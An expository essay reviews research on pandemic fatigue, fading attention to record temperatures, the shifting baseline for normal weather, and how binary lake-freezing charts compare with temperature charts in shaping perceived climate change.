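In *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours*, Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues examined how people's behaviour changed relative to the strictness of government rules. They compared a daily index of how strict each government's rules were with 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries, collected between April and November 2020, and with mobile-phone location data from 124 countries. Their baseline was the first month after each country imposed a closure.

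By days 150 to 180, avoidance of gatherings had fallen by 0.68 points on a five-point scale and avoidance of going out by 0.54. By days 210 to 240, these falls had shrunk to 0.54 and 0.46 points. In the phone data, visits to shops and leisure venues followed a similar pattern, rising by 19 percentage points relative to what the rules would predict, then falling back to about 16 points above. Mask wearing, by contrast, had risen by 0.73 points by days 150 to 180 and by 0.99 points by days 210 to 240.

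Rules loosened as the months passed, so the effects of time and policy are hard to separate. In some models, the researchers credited the rules with every change in behaviour that either the rules or the passage of time could explain, and found that time still predicted what was left over. *Flagging vs. rising adherence*, Petherick's account of the project, adds that people never went back to their old habits in this period. Movement rose slowly after the first weeks of lockdown but settled far below its pre-pandemic level, as if each society had found an amount of distancing that it could keep up.

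The decline in distancing could have several explanations. Distancing costs money, but that was probably not the main reason, since poor countries and unemployed people did not relax fastest. If anything, residents of richer countries seemed more likely to relax. Enforcement may have weakened and then tightened, but nobody had consistent data on it across countries.

Changes in perceived danger are a stronger candidate explanation. Petherick and colleagues added the trend in national deaths, Google searches for the virus and the temperature to their models. The decline in distancing remained, so a falling death rate cannot explain all of it, but the later recovery became much smaller. Much of the return to distancing in the autumn therefore looks like a response to worsening news or colder weather. If people were responding to the news, they were still noticing the figures eight months into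 the pandemic.

Petherick's main argument for fatigue rests on the contrast between masks and distancing. If people had been responding mainly to danger, she reasons, they would have tightened or relaxed every precaution together. Staying at home gets harder the longer it lasts, while wearing a mask becomes a habit. But someone who believes that a mask protects her has a reason to wear one more and stay at home less, even if she isn't tired of precautions. Petherick partly acknowledges this when she suggests that people may have grown confident that they could go out without catching the virus. Mask use may also have risen because masks, scarce at first, became easier to get and official advice on them grew clearer over the year.

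In countries where people tend to trust strangers, visits to shops and leisure venues peaked at 15 points above the starting month, compared with 24 points in countries with less trust in strangers. Trust in government institutions had no consistent effect. Petherick's explanation is that there is little point in making the sacrifice of staying at home if you doubt that others will do the same.

This evidence does not directly show whether people stopped noticing the death toll. The people surveyed were living under restrictive rules, and giving up on a rule that keeps you from your family is different from no longer noticing how many people have died. Someone who checks the death count every morning and then goes to a party has given up on the rules but still notices the toll.

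### Measuring the tiredness itself

Another project tried to measure both kinds of weariness with a six-item survey, the Pandemic Fatigue Scale. Some items are about being tired of precautions, and others are about being tired of news and information on the pandemic. Between October 2020 and September 2021, 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany completed it. Most answered once, but several hundred Danes answered repeatedly, so the researchers could follow the same people over time.

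Fatigue rose until March 2021, levelled off for a while in Germany, and then fell in both countries until September. It fell quickly once the epidemic slowed, which suggests that fatigue is not a permanent loss of patience.

People who scored high on the scale kept themselves less informed. The standardised coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 in simple cases, was about −0.5 in both countries, compared with about −0.2 for distancing and −0.1 to −0.2 for masks. The scale's questions about being tired of information come close to asking whether people follow it less, so a strong link was likely from the start. This weakens the result as a measure of people tiring of a risk indicator, although it at first looks like the closest thing to a direct one in the COVID-19 research.

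The Danes who answered repeatedly provide a stricter test. When a person's fatigue rose above their own average, their efforts to stay informed fell only slightly (coefficient −0.06). Differences between people were far larger than changes within any one person. In the general surveys, fatigue was more strongly associated with a lack of trust in institutions than with any other trait or attitude measured. Younger people were more fatigued, and so were people who worried more about the pandemic's consequences for themselves and society. The finding about worry does not fit the idea that fatigue is numbness.

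The same team ran an experiment with 1,584 Americans. One group wrote about things that had recently discouraged them from taking precautions, another wrote about things that had encouraged them, and a control group wrote about ordinary events. The discouraged group then reported weaker intentions to follow the advice, averaging 5.65, compared with 5.94 for the encouraged group and 5.86 for the controls. So demotivation can slightly lower people's intentions just after they have written about it. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have guessed which answers were expected. The experiment also did not test whether months of bad news cause demotivation.

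### "Behavioural fatigue" in British policy

In Britain, concern that the public might tire of restrictions influenced official advice before anyone had measured such fatigue. The UK's pandemic inquiry reported in November 2025 that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had advised until 14 and 15 March 2020 that restrictions should wait until closer to the peak of infections. According to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*, they believed the public might tire of complying. The government imposed a mandatory lockdown on 23 March.

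In *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry rejects the criticism that the lockdown was wrong, but blames the British governments for acting so late that they had no other choice. Dunton (2025) reports in *Covid Inquiry* that the failure to act sooner could have caused more than 20,000 deaths. That estimate covers the whole delay, and fear of fatigue was only one reason for the delay.

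Behavioural scientists have objected to the theory since 2020. When Boris Johnson, who was prime minister in 2020, raised it again in his evidence to the inquiry, the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural research to public policy, said the government's decision-making was at odds with behavioural science. The fullest case against the theory is The BMJ's *The concept of “fatigue” in tackling covid-19*, by the psychologists Susan Michie, Robert West and Nigel Harvey. Michie and West were members of the group that advised the government on behaviour.

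They note that "fatigue" can mean feeling tired, performing worse after long effort, or distress from a prolonged bad situation, and they ask whether the British evidence shows any of these. They look for a steady decline in compliance and do not find one. In a large University College London survey, the share of people who followed most of the rules stayed high from March 2020. The share who followed all of them fell at first and had barely changed since July. Part of that fall came in late May, when the government defended Dominic Cummings, an adviser many people believed had broken the rules, and trust in the government dropped sharply.

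The best example from Michie and her co-authors is self-isolation. Only about 20% of people with symptoms stayed at home as instructed, but the rate had been about that low throughout, so a cause that grew worse with time, such as fatigue, cannot explain it. They blame work, family duties and lack of savings.

The British survey contradicts Petherick and colleagues less than it appears to, since both found an early decline followed by a plateau. The survey asked people whether they were following the rules, and people can keep saying yes while the rules change or their understanding of them becomes less exact. Petherick and colleagues compared behaviour with the strictness of the rules in force, which is a better way to detect falling compliance. The British study is more convincing on causes because it links compliance to particular events and hardships, whereas Petherick and colleagues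 infer fatigue mainly because other explanations don't account for everything.

Neither side's evidence supports delaying a lockdown to save up compliance. Delay makes sense only if compliance is limited, runs out quickly, and would be higher at the peak if the lockdown started later. Petherick's data show that compliance declined partially over five or six months and then stopped declining, with people still moving about far less than before the pandemic. She says the closures did not seem to be losing their effect. On these figures, even someone convinced of pandemic fatigue would have had no reason to wait in March 2020.

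### Vaccines and politics

The studies of tweets and behaviour stop before the end of 2020. Petherick and colleagues chose that cutoff so that vaccines would not complicate their results. Nearly three-quarters of the first million American deaths came after these studies end. Surveys measured attention in that later period, but two large changes could have lowered it even without fatigue.

Vaccination changed what the death toll implied about a reader's own risk. In spring 2020, a rising count meant personal danger for almost every adult. By early 2022 the total was much larger, but a healthy vaccinated adult could reasonably conclude that her own risk had fallen. If she then paid less attention to the number, a survey that asked only how closely people followed the news could not distinguish her from someone who had stopped caring. Researchers would have to compare people at similar personal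 risk, or ask separately about danger to oneself and danger to others.

From the beginning, politics influenced how Americans saw the risk of COVID-19. Dyer and Kolic cite a study by Barrios and Hochberg, who combined internet searches with daily travel records. They found that in 2020, before the death toll had had much time to become familiar, American regions with more Trump voters behaved as if they thought the risk was lower. The partisan gap in Pew's surveys also suggests a political influence, though local outbreaks may account for some of it. People take their sense of how alarming a number is partly from the politicians and broadcasters they trust, and in the United States those sources disagreed about the death toll almost from the start.

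## Record temperatures that stop being remarkable

Unlike the COVID-19 death toll, which could only rise and so reached a new high with every release, global temperature goes up and down from year to year. A new high is therefore uncertain, which makes it more newsworthy than the carbon dioxide record set every May. People also need no scientific training to understand "the hottest year on record."

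### How often records should happen

Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Record-breaking temperatures reveal a warming climate*, start from a climate that is not changing. If the temperatures of n years are independent draws from the same distribution, each year is equally likely to be the hottest, so the latest has a 1/n chance of setting a record. That is 10% for the tenth year and 1% for the hundredth, whatever the shape of the distribution. The expected number of records is the sum of these chances, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is close to ln n + 0.577. Over 175 years, that is fewer than six.

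In an unchanging climate, record temperatures should become rarer as measurements accumulate, so if they don't, the climate is probably changing. Global temperature series begin around 1850, and their 174th and 175th years, 2023 and 2024, both set records. If years were independent, the chance of this in an unchanging climate would be 1/174 × 1/175, or about one in 30,000. The true odds are less extreme because neighbouring years are not fully independent. El Niño, a recurring warm phase of the tropical Pacific, raised global temperatures in both years, according to The Independent's *Warning over ‘virtually impossible’ climate goal as global temperatures send shockwaves* (2025).

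Wergen and Krug also worked out how much warming adds to the record rate. They assumed that the temperature on a given calendar day follows a bell curve with a constant spread σ and an average that rises by v degrees a year. After n years the chance of a record is then approximately

1/n + 0.48 (v/σ) √ln(n²/8π).

At 187 European weather stations, maximum temperatures rose by 0.047 °C a year between 1976 and 2005, with a spread of 3.4 °C around that trend. For the thirtieth year, the formula gives each day a 0.046 chance of setting a heat record, compared with 0.033 without warming. That amounts to 17 record days a year at each station instead of 12, and the stations did average about 17 in 2005. Most of the local heat records that European newspapers could have reported that year would therefore have happened without warming, and only the excess was evidence of it.

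If warming continues at the same pace, the rate of new records eventually stops falling and levels off. Wergen and Krug estimate that late in this century Europeans will still see about 12 days a year hotter than any measured on the same date since 1976, compared with about three in an unchanging climate. Records would then be strong evidence of warming but also routine.

A record in the 177th year of an unchanging climate would carry about 7.5 bits, by the measure of information from the start of the report. In November 2026 the European Union's Copernicus climate service gave 2026 about a 20% chance of matching or passing 2024, according to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026). For a reader who accepts that forecast, a record in 2026 would carry only 2.3 bits.

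### Hot years and news coverage

The World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency, put 2024 at 1.55 °C above the pre-industrial average, breaking the record set in 2023. It put the first eight months of 2025 at 1.42 °C. CU Boulder's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026) ranks 2025 as the third-warmest year on record. In Copernicus's separate temperature series, 2024 is the only year before 2026 to exceed 1.5 °C.

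Media Matters, a group that monitors American news, counts the minutes that the main broadcast television networks spend on climate change each year. The figures in the table come from Common Dreams (2024) and from Media Matters' *How broadcast TV networks covered climate change in 2024* and *How broadcast TV networks covered climate change in 2025*.

| Year | Global temperature | Minutes of climate coverage |
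|---|---|---|
| 2021 | cooler than any of the next three record-ranking years below | 1,316 |
| 2022 | cooler than 2023, 2024 and 2025 | 1,374 |
| 2023 | warmest on record at the time | 1,032 |
| 2024 | new record | 771 |
| 2025 | third-warmest | 505 |

Coverage fell by about a quarter in each of the two record years, and by 35% in 2025. The Media and Climate Change Observatory found a similar decline in a wider count, which covers 131 newspapers, radio stations and television channels in 59 countries. Its report, *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming*, puts coverage in 2025 at 14% below 2024 and 38% below the 2021 peak. These figures imply that coverage in 2024, the hottest year ever measured, was already about 28% below the peak.

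Whether a year sets a temperature record is a binary indicator, like the charts of frozen and unfrozen lakes that psychologists have used in experiments. The year 2025 set no record, even though it was hotter than every year before 2023. The lack of a record may explain part of the steeper fall in 2025, but it cannot explain the falls in 2023 and 2024, when records were set.

Causes other than indicator fatigue are at least as likely to explain the fall in climate coverage. Grist reports that the Trump administration threatened to revoke the licences of major networks over coverage the president disliked, and it quotes an observer who thinks media owners have become afraid to cover climate change. The Nation (2026) reports deep cuts to the climate teams at the Washington Post and CBS. Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* reports that coverage in 248 American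 online outlets fell by almost 32% in 2025. That is more than twice the global decline, which also suggests causes particular to the United States. *Media Shied Away From Climate Coverage in 2025 Despite Increased Reader Interest* (2026) reports that readers wanted more coverage. If that is right, the decline began in newsrooms and is not indicator fatigue among the public. These counts also cover all climate news, so we cannot tell from them whether the 2024 record drew fewer headlines than the 2023 one.

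A year can include an extreme month without setting an annual record. November 2026 averaged 2.05 °C above pre-industrial levels, the first month above 2 °C, according to an analysis by the news agency AFP in Pakistan Times' *November 2026 becomes first month more than 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures* (2026). It beat the previous largest monthly departure by 0.27 °C. Yet Copernicus forecast that 2026 as a whole would most likely be the second-warmest year on record.

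Climate agencies and reporters can fill such gaps with other records. Reuters' *2025 likely among warmest years on record* (2025) reported that Copernicus said in December 2025 that 2023 to 2025 would probably be the first three-year period to average more than 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. Baddour (2026), in *Global Temperatures Surpass 2 Degrees Above Pre-Industrial Levels for First Consecutive Week*, reported a weekly record. With so many possible periods and places, some record will fall in almost any warm year, so news of a record becomes less informative.

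Ranking many years together avoids much of this trouble. In November 2026 the WMO reported that the past 12 years were the 12 warmest since about 1850, according to Reuters' *This year set to be one of four hottest on record* (2026). If the climate were not changing and each year's temperature were independent of the others, the chance of that would be less than one in a billion billion. The WMO could make the same kind of statement in 2025, when there was no annual record to announce.

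### Downs's issue-attention cycle

In the classic account of fading public interest, *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that public perception of most American domestic crises follows "a systematic cycle of heightening public interest and then increasing boredom" more than it follows real conditions. His account does not depend on numbers. He was writing during a surge of concern about pollution and expected that concern to fade.

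Downs divided the cycle into five stages. In the first, a problem is already bad but only experts and interest groups worry about it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, people realise how much a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, others avoid thinking about the problem because it feels threatening, and others grow bored, usually while a newer issue is emerging. In the last stage, the problem gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

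In Downs's account, people stop paying attention because they have learned what a solution would demand of them, not because of habituation or numbness to large figures. A more striking number would not regain their attention for long, though a less demanding solution might.

Downs thought the cycle mainly affects problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves. Climate change clearly meets the second condition, since most people benefit from cheap fossil fuels. It fits the other two less well, because heat reaches everyone and fires and floods make dramatic television. Climate change should therefore return to the news more often than a typical issue.

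Downs also predicted that a problem which has been through the cycle keeps more attention than it had before its discovery. Climate coverage fits this prediction, since 2025 was far below the peak but still ranked tenth of the 22 years the observatory has tracked. This is weak evidence, though, because stages of no fixed length can fit many different curves. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that government organisations' activity peaked during or just after the peak of public concern. Downs gives the example of the Office of Economic Opportunity, an American anti-poverty agency that kept running after poverty had faded as a public issue. A brief period of attention can therefore have lasting effects if governments use it to create institutions.

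### What people count as normal weather

Moore and colleagues measured how quickly people get used to changed weather conditions, which Downs did not do. They used 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million users posted from identifiable places in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They picked out tweets about weather with a list of words and checked the method by hand on 6,000 tweets.

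For each county and week of the year, the researchers then calculated the average temperature from 1981 to 1990, the earliest decade in their temperature data. Some places and seasons had warmed a lot since then, while others had barely changed or had cooled. This let them compare how people reacted to the same departure from the 1981–1990 average where it was new and where it had become common.

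They mainly used a lag model, a regression in which earlier years can affect the present. It relates the number of weather tweets in a county in a given week to how far that week's temperature was from the 1981–1990 average, and to the departures from that average in the same week of the previous 15 years. If recent experience changes what people think of as normal, rather than people judging the weather against a fixed past, earlier departures should offset the current one, so a cold week should draw fewer comments after a run of cold years. The model also controls for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, lasting differences between counties, and changes that affected the whole country in a given year.

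Past unusual temperatures did offset the effect of current ones on how much people commented. Among the coldest quarter of observations, a week 3 °C colder than the 1981–1990 average drew extra comments at first but stopped doing so once a county had seen such weeks for more than five years in a row. The decline depended on temperatures from two to eight years earlier, and most strongly on those from two to four years earlier. In hot and humid places, extra comments about unusual heat declined even faster, although those estimates are less precise.

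### Why the researchers measured mood

Fewer tweets about the weather could mean that people had adapted to extreme temperatures, for example by buying air conditioners, or only that they had come to see them as normal. Tweet counts cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

Moore and colleagues therefore needed a measure of harm for the same people, places and weeks. They used two programs to score the balance of positive and negative words in tweets that did not mention the weather. If weather tweets were included, people who had merely stopped complaining about the heat would look happier. They then applied the same kind of lag model to the scores.

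People commented less on unusual temperatures over time, but the effect on their mood did not fade, which suggests they had not adapted. In UC Davis' *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather*, Moore warned that people's silence about the weather "doesn't mean it's not making them worse off". Mood doesn't always reflect adaptation, since air conditioning could save lives during heatwaves without improving the mood of people's tweets. But *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* cites research on suicide rates and emergency department visits that also found a lack of adaptation to rising temperatures.

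### Why steady warming can feel like no warming

The lag model leads to a formula for the temperature that people treat as normal. Let T be the temperature in year y, and let B be the baseline that people compare it with. Then

B(y) = w₂T(y−2) + w₃T(y−3) + … + w₈T(y−8),

where the weights w add up to 1 and come from the estimated influence of each earlier year. If the climate warms by a constant g degrees a year, the temperature k years ago was lower than today's by gk. The felt anomaly, which is the gap between T and B, is therefore

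g(2w₂ + 3w₃ + … + 8w₈) = gL,

where L is the average lag in years. With warming of 0.03 °C a year and an average lag of five years, the felt anomaly is 0.03 × 5 = 0.15 °C.

| Years of steady warming | Total warming | Felt anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 °C | 0.15 °C |
| 25 | 0.75 °C | 0.15 °C |
| 50 | 1.5 °C | 0.15 °C |
| 100 | 3.0 °C | 0.15 °C |

The formula does not include the number of years since warming began, so the felt anomaly depends on how fast the climate is warming, not on how far it has warmed. If the rate doubled to 0.06 °C a year, the felt anomaly would rise to 0.30 °C over the following eight years and then stay there. This limit is stricter than the logarithmic response to death tolls, under which felt size keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Since the two to four years before the present carry the most weight, the real average lag may be shorter than five years,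 which would make the felt anomaly even smaller.

Ordinary variation between years can easily hide a gap of that size. Moore and colleagues applied their baseline to 40 climate simulations of the continental United States under a high-emissions scenario. The temperature anomalies became very large over the century relative to 1981–2010, but averaged slightly above zero relative to the moving baseline. People would have found 26% of years cooler than normal, compared with about 50% without any warming. If anomalies from the moving baseline follow a bell curve, a share of 26% means that their average is only about 0.64 standard deviations above zero. Slower warming would bring the share closer to 50%.

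Warming can disappear from published figures in the same way if their baseline moves. On 28 November 2026 the world was 2.3 °C warmer than the pre-industrial average for that date but only 1.4 °C warmer than the 1991–2020 average, according to the AFP analysis. The newer baseline already included the other 0.9 °C. *Decoding climate anomalies* shows that the European heatwave of 2003 looks extreme against a 30-year average but unremarkable against the average for the hot, dry years 2018 to 2022. Unlike a person's memory, a published baseline can be kept fixed by its publisher.

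### How far the Twitter evidence goes

People who tweet from identifiable locations are not a representative sample of Americans, and people can notice the heat without tweeting about it. News organisations wrote less than 5% of the tweets in a sample the researchers inspected, but journalists may still have influenced what other people tweeted about. If editors lost interest in unusual temperatures first, some of the public's apparent forgetting may reflect reduced news coverage.

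The results for heat are less certain than those for cold. When Moore and colleagues included hot places with dry air, the initial effect of unusual heat shrank and the estimates for earlier years became very uncertain. They took the weights for the moving baseline from the cold weeks, so their projection for a warming century depends on how quickly people got used to unusual cold. They argue this is cautious, because people seemed to get used to heat faster. The study covers only average temperatures, and the researchers expect that storms, fires and floods may be harder to normalise.

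It is less clear whether any of this changes what people think about climate change. In a simple first analysis, Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change was related to temperature anomalies measured against the moving baseline, even after accounting for warming since the 1980s. They say more work is needed to establish the connection.

Evidence from much older sources supports the idea of a moving baseline. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* compares centuries of written accounts of droughts and floods with natural evidence of the same events. The written accounts overstated or understated an event's severity depending on similar events before it. But chroniclers tended to record the unusual and leave out the normal, so this evidence, like the tweets, reflects what people thought worth recording.

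Unlike the weather people feel, a record compares today with the whole series, including years that nobody remembers. In *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, Hyde and Albarracín (2023) tested whether breaking a record affects how hot people think it has been, apart from the heat itself. Whether a hot day breaks a local record depends partly on luck. Three days at 100 °F (38 °C) in Philadelphia would break no records in the first week of July but three in the last week, because of when past heatwaves fell. The researchers matched 1,605 American adults to the number of record days in their counties in 2022 and asked them how that year's heat across the country compared with earlier years.

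Each record day moved the average answer by 0.008 points on a five-point scale, after accounting for how hot the county had been. The average person had 7.2 such days, which adds up to about 0.06 points. Sixteen record days made about as much difference as being a Democrat instead of an independent. The effect seemed larger among Republicans and people who doubted climate change, but the differences were not statistically significant. Record days also did not significantly change belief in climate change. Records still had a small effect on how people saw the heat in a year when 84% of the sample lived through at least one. A survey of a single year cannot show whether the effect shrinks as records become more common.

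## Lakes that stop freezing: a yes/no chart against a gradual one

Skaters in Princeton, New Jersey, used to crowd onto Lake Carnegie every winter. The town's winters have warmed by about 4 °F (2.2 °C) since 1970, and the ice is now rarely thick enough to hold anyone, Grist reports. In 2020 Grace Liu, then an undergraduate at Princeton University, interviewed long-time residents and searched newspaper archives to learn the lake's history. Residents had noticed the loss of skating but didn't necessarily connect it with climate change. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, which Liu co-wrote, says the lake made her and her colleagues wonder whether yes/no data could help people notice slow warming even as their sense of normal weather shifts.

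### The invented town and the real lakes

In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues recruited 799 Americans online and told them about Townsville, an invented town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Half saw a chart of Townsville's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other half saw a chart with one dot for each winter, placed at "Froze" or "Did not freeze". Everyone then rated, from 1 to 10, how much climate change had affected the town, how much its temperature had changed and how much the frequency of freezing had changed.

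The researchers built the charts in 18 pairs. For each lake chart, a computer generated 80 yes/no results using a probability of freezing that fell in a straight line and passed 50% at the midpoint. They then made a temperature series with the same correlation between value and year, between 0.1 (hardly any visible trend) and 0.7 (a strong one). They later repeated the test with 247 people and real records from five lakes.

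| Average rating | Invented town, temperature chart | Invented town, lake chart | Real lakes, temperature chart | Real lakes, lake chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact of climate change | 6.6 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Change in temperature | 6.6 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Change in how often the lake freezes | 6.4 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 8.0 |

The journal version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports that perceived impact for the invented town was 0.40 standard deviations higher with the lake chart than with the temperature chart (95% interval 0.26 to 0.54). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the lake chart would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who saw the temperature chart about 61% of the time. This moderate effect held at every level of correlation and appeared again in a replication with 440 people. In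 a further experiment with 301 people, the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures in case viewers had missed the rise, but the lake chart still produced higher ratings.

People who saw the lake chart, which showed no temperatures, thought the temperature had changed more than people who saw the temperature chart did. Liu and colleagues call this counter-intuitive. The lake-chart group may have been partly right, though. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the average winter temperature falls below some cutoff. Recording only whether the lake froze discards information, which weakens the correlation with time. If winters vary in a bell curve around steady warming and the cutoff is near the middle of the range, a correlation of 0.47 in the lake record implies one of about 0.55 in the underlying temperatures. So a lake chart implies stronger warming than a temperature chart with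 the same correlation.

The comparison with real lakes has a different weakness. The researchers started with 20 lakes that freeze in some winters and not in others, and picked the five with the strongest trend in freezing. A lake can show a strong trend partly by luck, and the procedure didn't ensure that temperatures at those five lakes rose equally clearly. The test is good evidence that people respond to real lake charts as they do to invented ones, but the invented charts are better evidence that the format itself matters.

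### Seeing a break that isn't there

Liu and colleagues proposed that dots in two rows seem more alarming than a scatter of rising temperatures because viewers see a sudden break in the yes/no series. They showed each of 398 people one of three lake charts or one of the three matching temperature charts and asked whether there was a changepoint, meaning a pronounced departure from the typical pattern. The underlying trend was gradual in every chart. Of those who saw a lake chart, 73% said there was a changepoint, 20% were unsure and 7% said no, compared with 56%, 29% and 15% of those who saw a temperature chart. Everyone also had to pick the year of the biggest shift, and the years chosen by the lake group had about half as much variance.

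More than half the people who saw a temperature chart therefore also perceived a break that wasn't in the data. The question's wording may have encouraged this, because one unusual winter could count as a pronounced departure from the typical pattern.

### The changepoint model

Liu and colleagues wrote a statistical model to find out whether a careful reasoner would make the same mistake. The model starts from the assumption that the series changed once, abruptly, and works out how probable each possible date is. Let x₁ to x_N be the observations, X the whole series, and δ the last observation before the change. Bayes' rule gives

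P(δ = i | X) ∝ P(δ = i) × P(x₁, …, xᵢ | θ₁) × P(xᵢ₊₁, …, x_N | θ₂).

The first term on the right is the probability, before seeing the data, of a break after observation i. The model sets it equal for all dates. The other two terms measure how well one freezing rate, θ₁, fits the winters before the break and another, θ₂, fits those after it. A date scores highly if the freezing rate is steady on each side of it but differs between the two sides.

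In this example, the chance of freezing falls steadily over ten winters, from 95% in the first to 5% in the last. One plausible outcome is that the lake freezes only in winters 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. The rates θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown, so we can average over all rates from 0 to 1, treating each as equally likely. A stretch of n winters with s freezes then has probability s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)!. For a break after winter 6, the first stretch has five freezes in six winters, which gives 1/42, and the second has none in four, which gives 1/5, so the score is their product, 1/210. Dividing the score for each of the nine possible breaks by the total of all nine scores gives that break's probability.

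| Break after winter | Freezes before | Freezes after | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 9 | 1/2520 | 3% |
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 8 | 1/1512 | 6% |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 7 | 1/672 | 13% |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 1/2100 | 4% |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1/900 | 10% |
| 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1/210 | 42% |
| 7 | 5 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 1/672 | 13% |
| 8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 1/1512 | 6% |
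| 9 | 5 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 1/2520 | 3% |

The chance of freezing fell by ten percentage points from each winter to the next, yet the calculation gives a 42% probability of a break immediately after winter 6, nearly four times what it would be if every position were equally likely. A person looking at the chart would probably choose the same place, because the lake never froze again.

For temperatures, the model replaces each freezing rate with a bell curve, which has an average μ and a variance σ². The probability of a temperature x is

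(1/√(2πσ²)) exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²).

The bell curve's average may change at the break, but its variance stays the same throughout. Slow warming can therefore look like scatter. If winters commonly land 4 °F above or below the average, one that is 2 °F warmer than earlier winters fits the average before the break almost as well as the average after it, and many break dates score about equally. Yes/no data have no separate variance parameter, because the freezing rate θ fixes the variance at θ(1 − θ). Four open winters in a row are therefore unlikely at a rate of five freezes in six.

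Liu and colleagues ran the model on 30 matched pairs of series. Its probabilities were more concentrated on particular years for the lake data than for the temperatures, as people's choices had been. When they reran the temperature data with the variance set to its true value divided by 2.6, the probabilities peaked more sharply. This happens because the formula divides every squared distance from the average by the variance. If one date was twice as likely as its neighbour, dividing the variance by 2.6 makes that date about six times as likely (2 to the power 2.6).

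Liu and colleagues call the model optimal, but it is optimal only for data that contain one break. It assigns probabilities only to possible break dates, and these must add up to 100%, so it assumes a break even when the data show a steady decline or no change at all. The model can explain why people agree on a year for the lake, but not why they believe there was a break.

### How much of the effect is the illusion?

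People who reported a changepoint gave higher ratings of climate impact. In the lake group they averaged 7.95, compared with 6.95 for everyone else, and in the temperature group they averaged 7.21, compared with 6.53. But the researchers did not control who saw a changepoint, and someone inclined to see a lot of change would probably both report one and rate the impact higher.

Even if seeing a break did raise people's ratings, these figures leave most of the gap between the groups unexplained. The lake group's overall average was 7.68 and the other group's was 6.91, a difference of 0.77. If only 56% of the lake group had seen a break instead of 73%, its average would have been about 0.17 lower. By this rough calculation, the extra people who saw a break account for about a fifth of the difference. The share could be larger if breaks in the lake chart also looked bigger, which a yes/no question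 wouldn't pick up.

Something else must also make the lake chart striking, and it may be that losing a skating lake upsets people more than a warmer average does. Liu and colleagues tested this with 200 people by labelling the same dots either "Froze" and "Did not freeze" or "Above 29 °F" and "Below 29 °F". The wording made some difference when the trend was unclear, but ratings were similar when it was clear. They also suggest that two rows of dots take less effort to read, but none of these experiments tested that directly.

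### Is the chart honest?

A lake chart can plot every point correctly and still lead most viewers to believe in a sudden change that did not happen. Liu and her co-authors reply that they never select data to exaggerate. "We are not hoodwinking people," co-author Rachit Dubey told Grist. The team also says that the two charts come from different datasets with equivalent trends.

That shows the data aren't false, but it doesn't answer the objection that the chart gives a false impression. A publisher who has read the study knows that about three in four viewers will probably see a break. A better defence is that the yes/no chart is more relevant to people who skate, because they care whether the lake freezes, not about the average temperature. There is also no correct rating of how affected a town is on a scale of 1 to 10, so nobody can say whether 7.5 is too high or 6.6 too low.

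The defence is weaker for some designs that Dubey recommends. In *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home*, Dubey praises a New York Times graphic that splits the rise in temperature into three coloured segments and so encourages "step-wise" thinking. The edges of those segments don't mark a threshold like the freezing point of water, so the designer chose where the steps go. Jennifer Marlon of the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication told Grist that binary visuals could convey urgency but tend to lose the complexity and richness of the data.

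A false break could also backfire. People who conclude that a lake stopped freezing in 1990 may take a freeze in 2015 as evidence against warming, though a lake that is becoming less likely to freeze should still freeze occasionally. A caption saying that the decline was gradual would address much of the objection. Nobody seems to have tested whether the lake chart would keep its effect with such a caption, and the trend-line experiment doesn't settle this because it added the line to the temperature chart.

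### Later studies and untested uses

Dubey told Grist that the findings explain why the "warming stripes" are so popular. These unlabelled blue and red bands show each year's global temperature. Dawson, Zhang and colleagues tested them in two experiments in *Know Your Stripes?*. In the first, 315 British adults saw the blue and red stripes, the same stripes in yellow and purple, or no chart. The unlabelled stripes did not change how risky people thought climate change was, how they felt about it or how they would divide a government budget, and people who saw them were less willing to cut their own emissions. Adding dates and temperatures made people's estimates of warming more accurate. An earlier conference summary, *Assessing the extent to which ‘warming stripes’ are an effective format*, reported that stripes led people to overestimate future temperatures.

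These results are stronger evidence against the claim about stripes than against the lake experiments. The stripes use many shades rather than two values. Dawson and colleagues compared people who saw the stripes with people who saw no chart, and asked about the whole planet. Liu and colleagues compared two charts and asked about the place shown in them. People's views of a town they have just heard of are much easier to change than their views of global warming.

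None of the lake experiments measured behaviour. The nearest evidence is *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026), in which Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested those messages on Americans. None of the messages increased donations to environmental causes.

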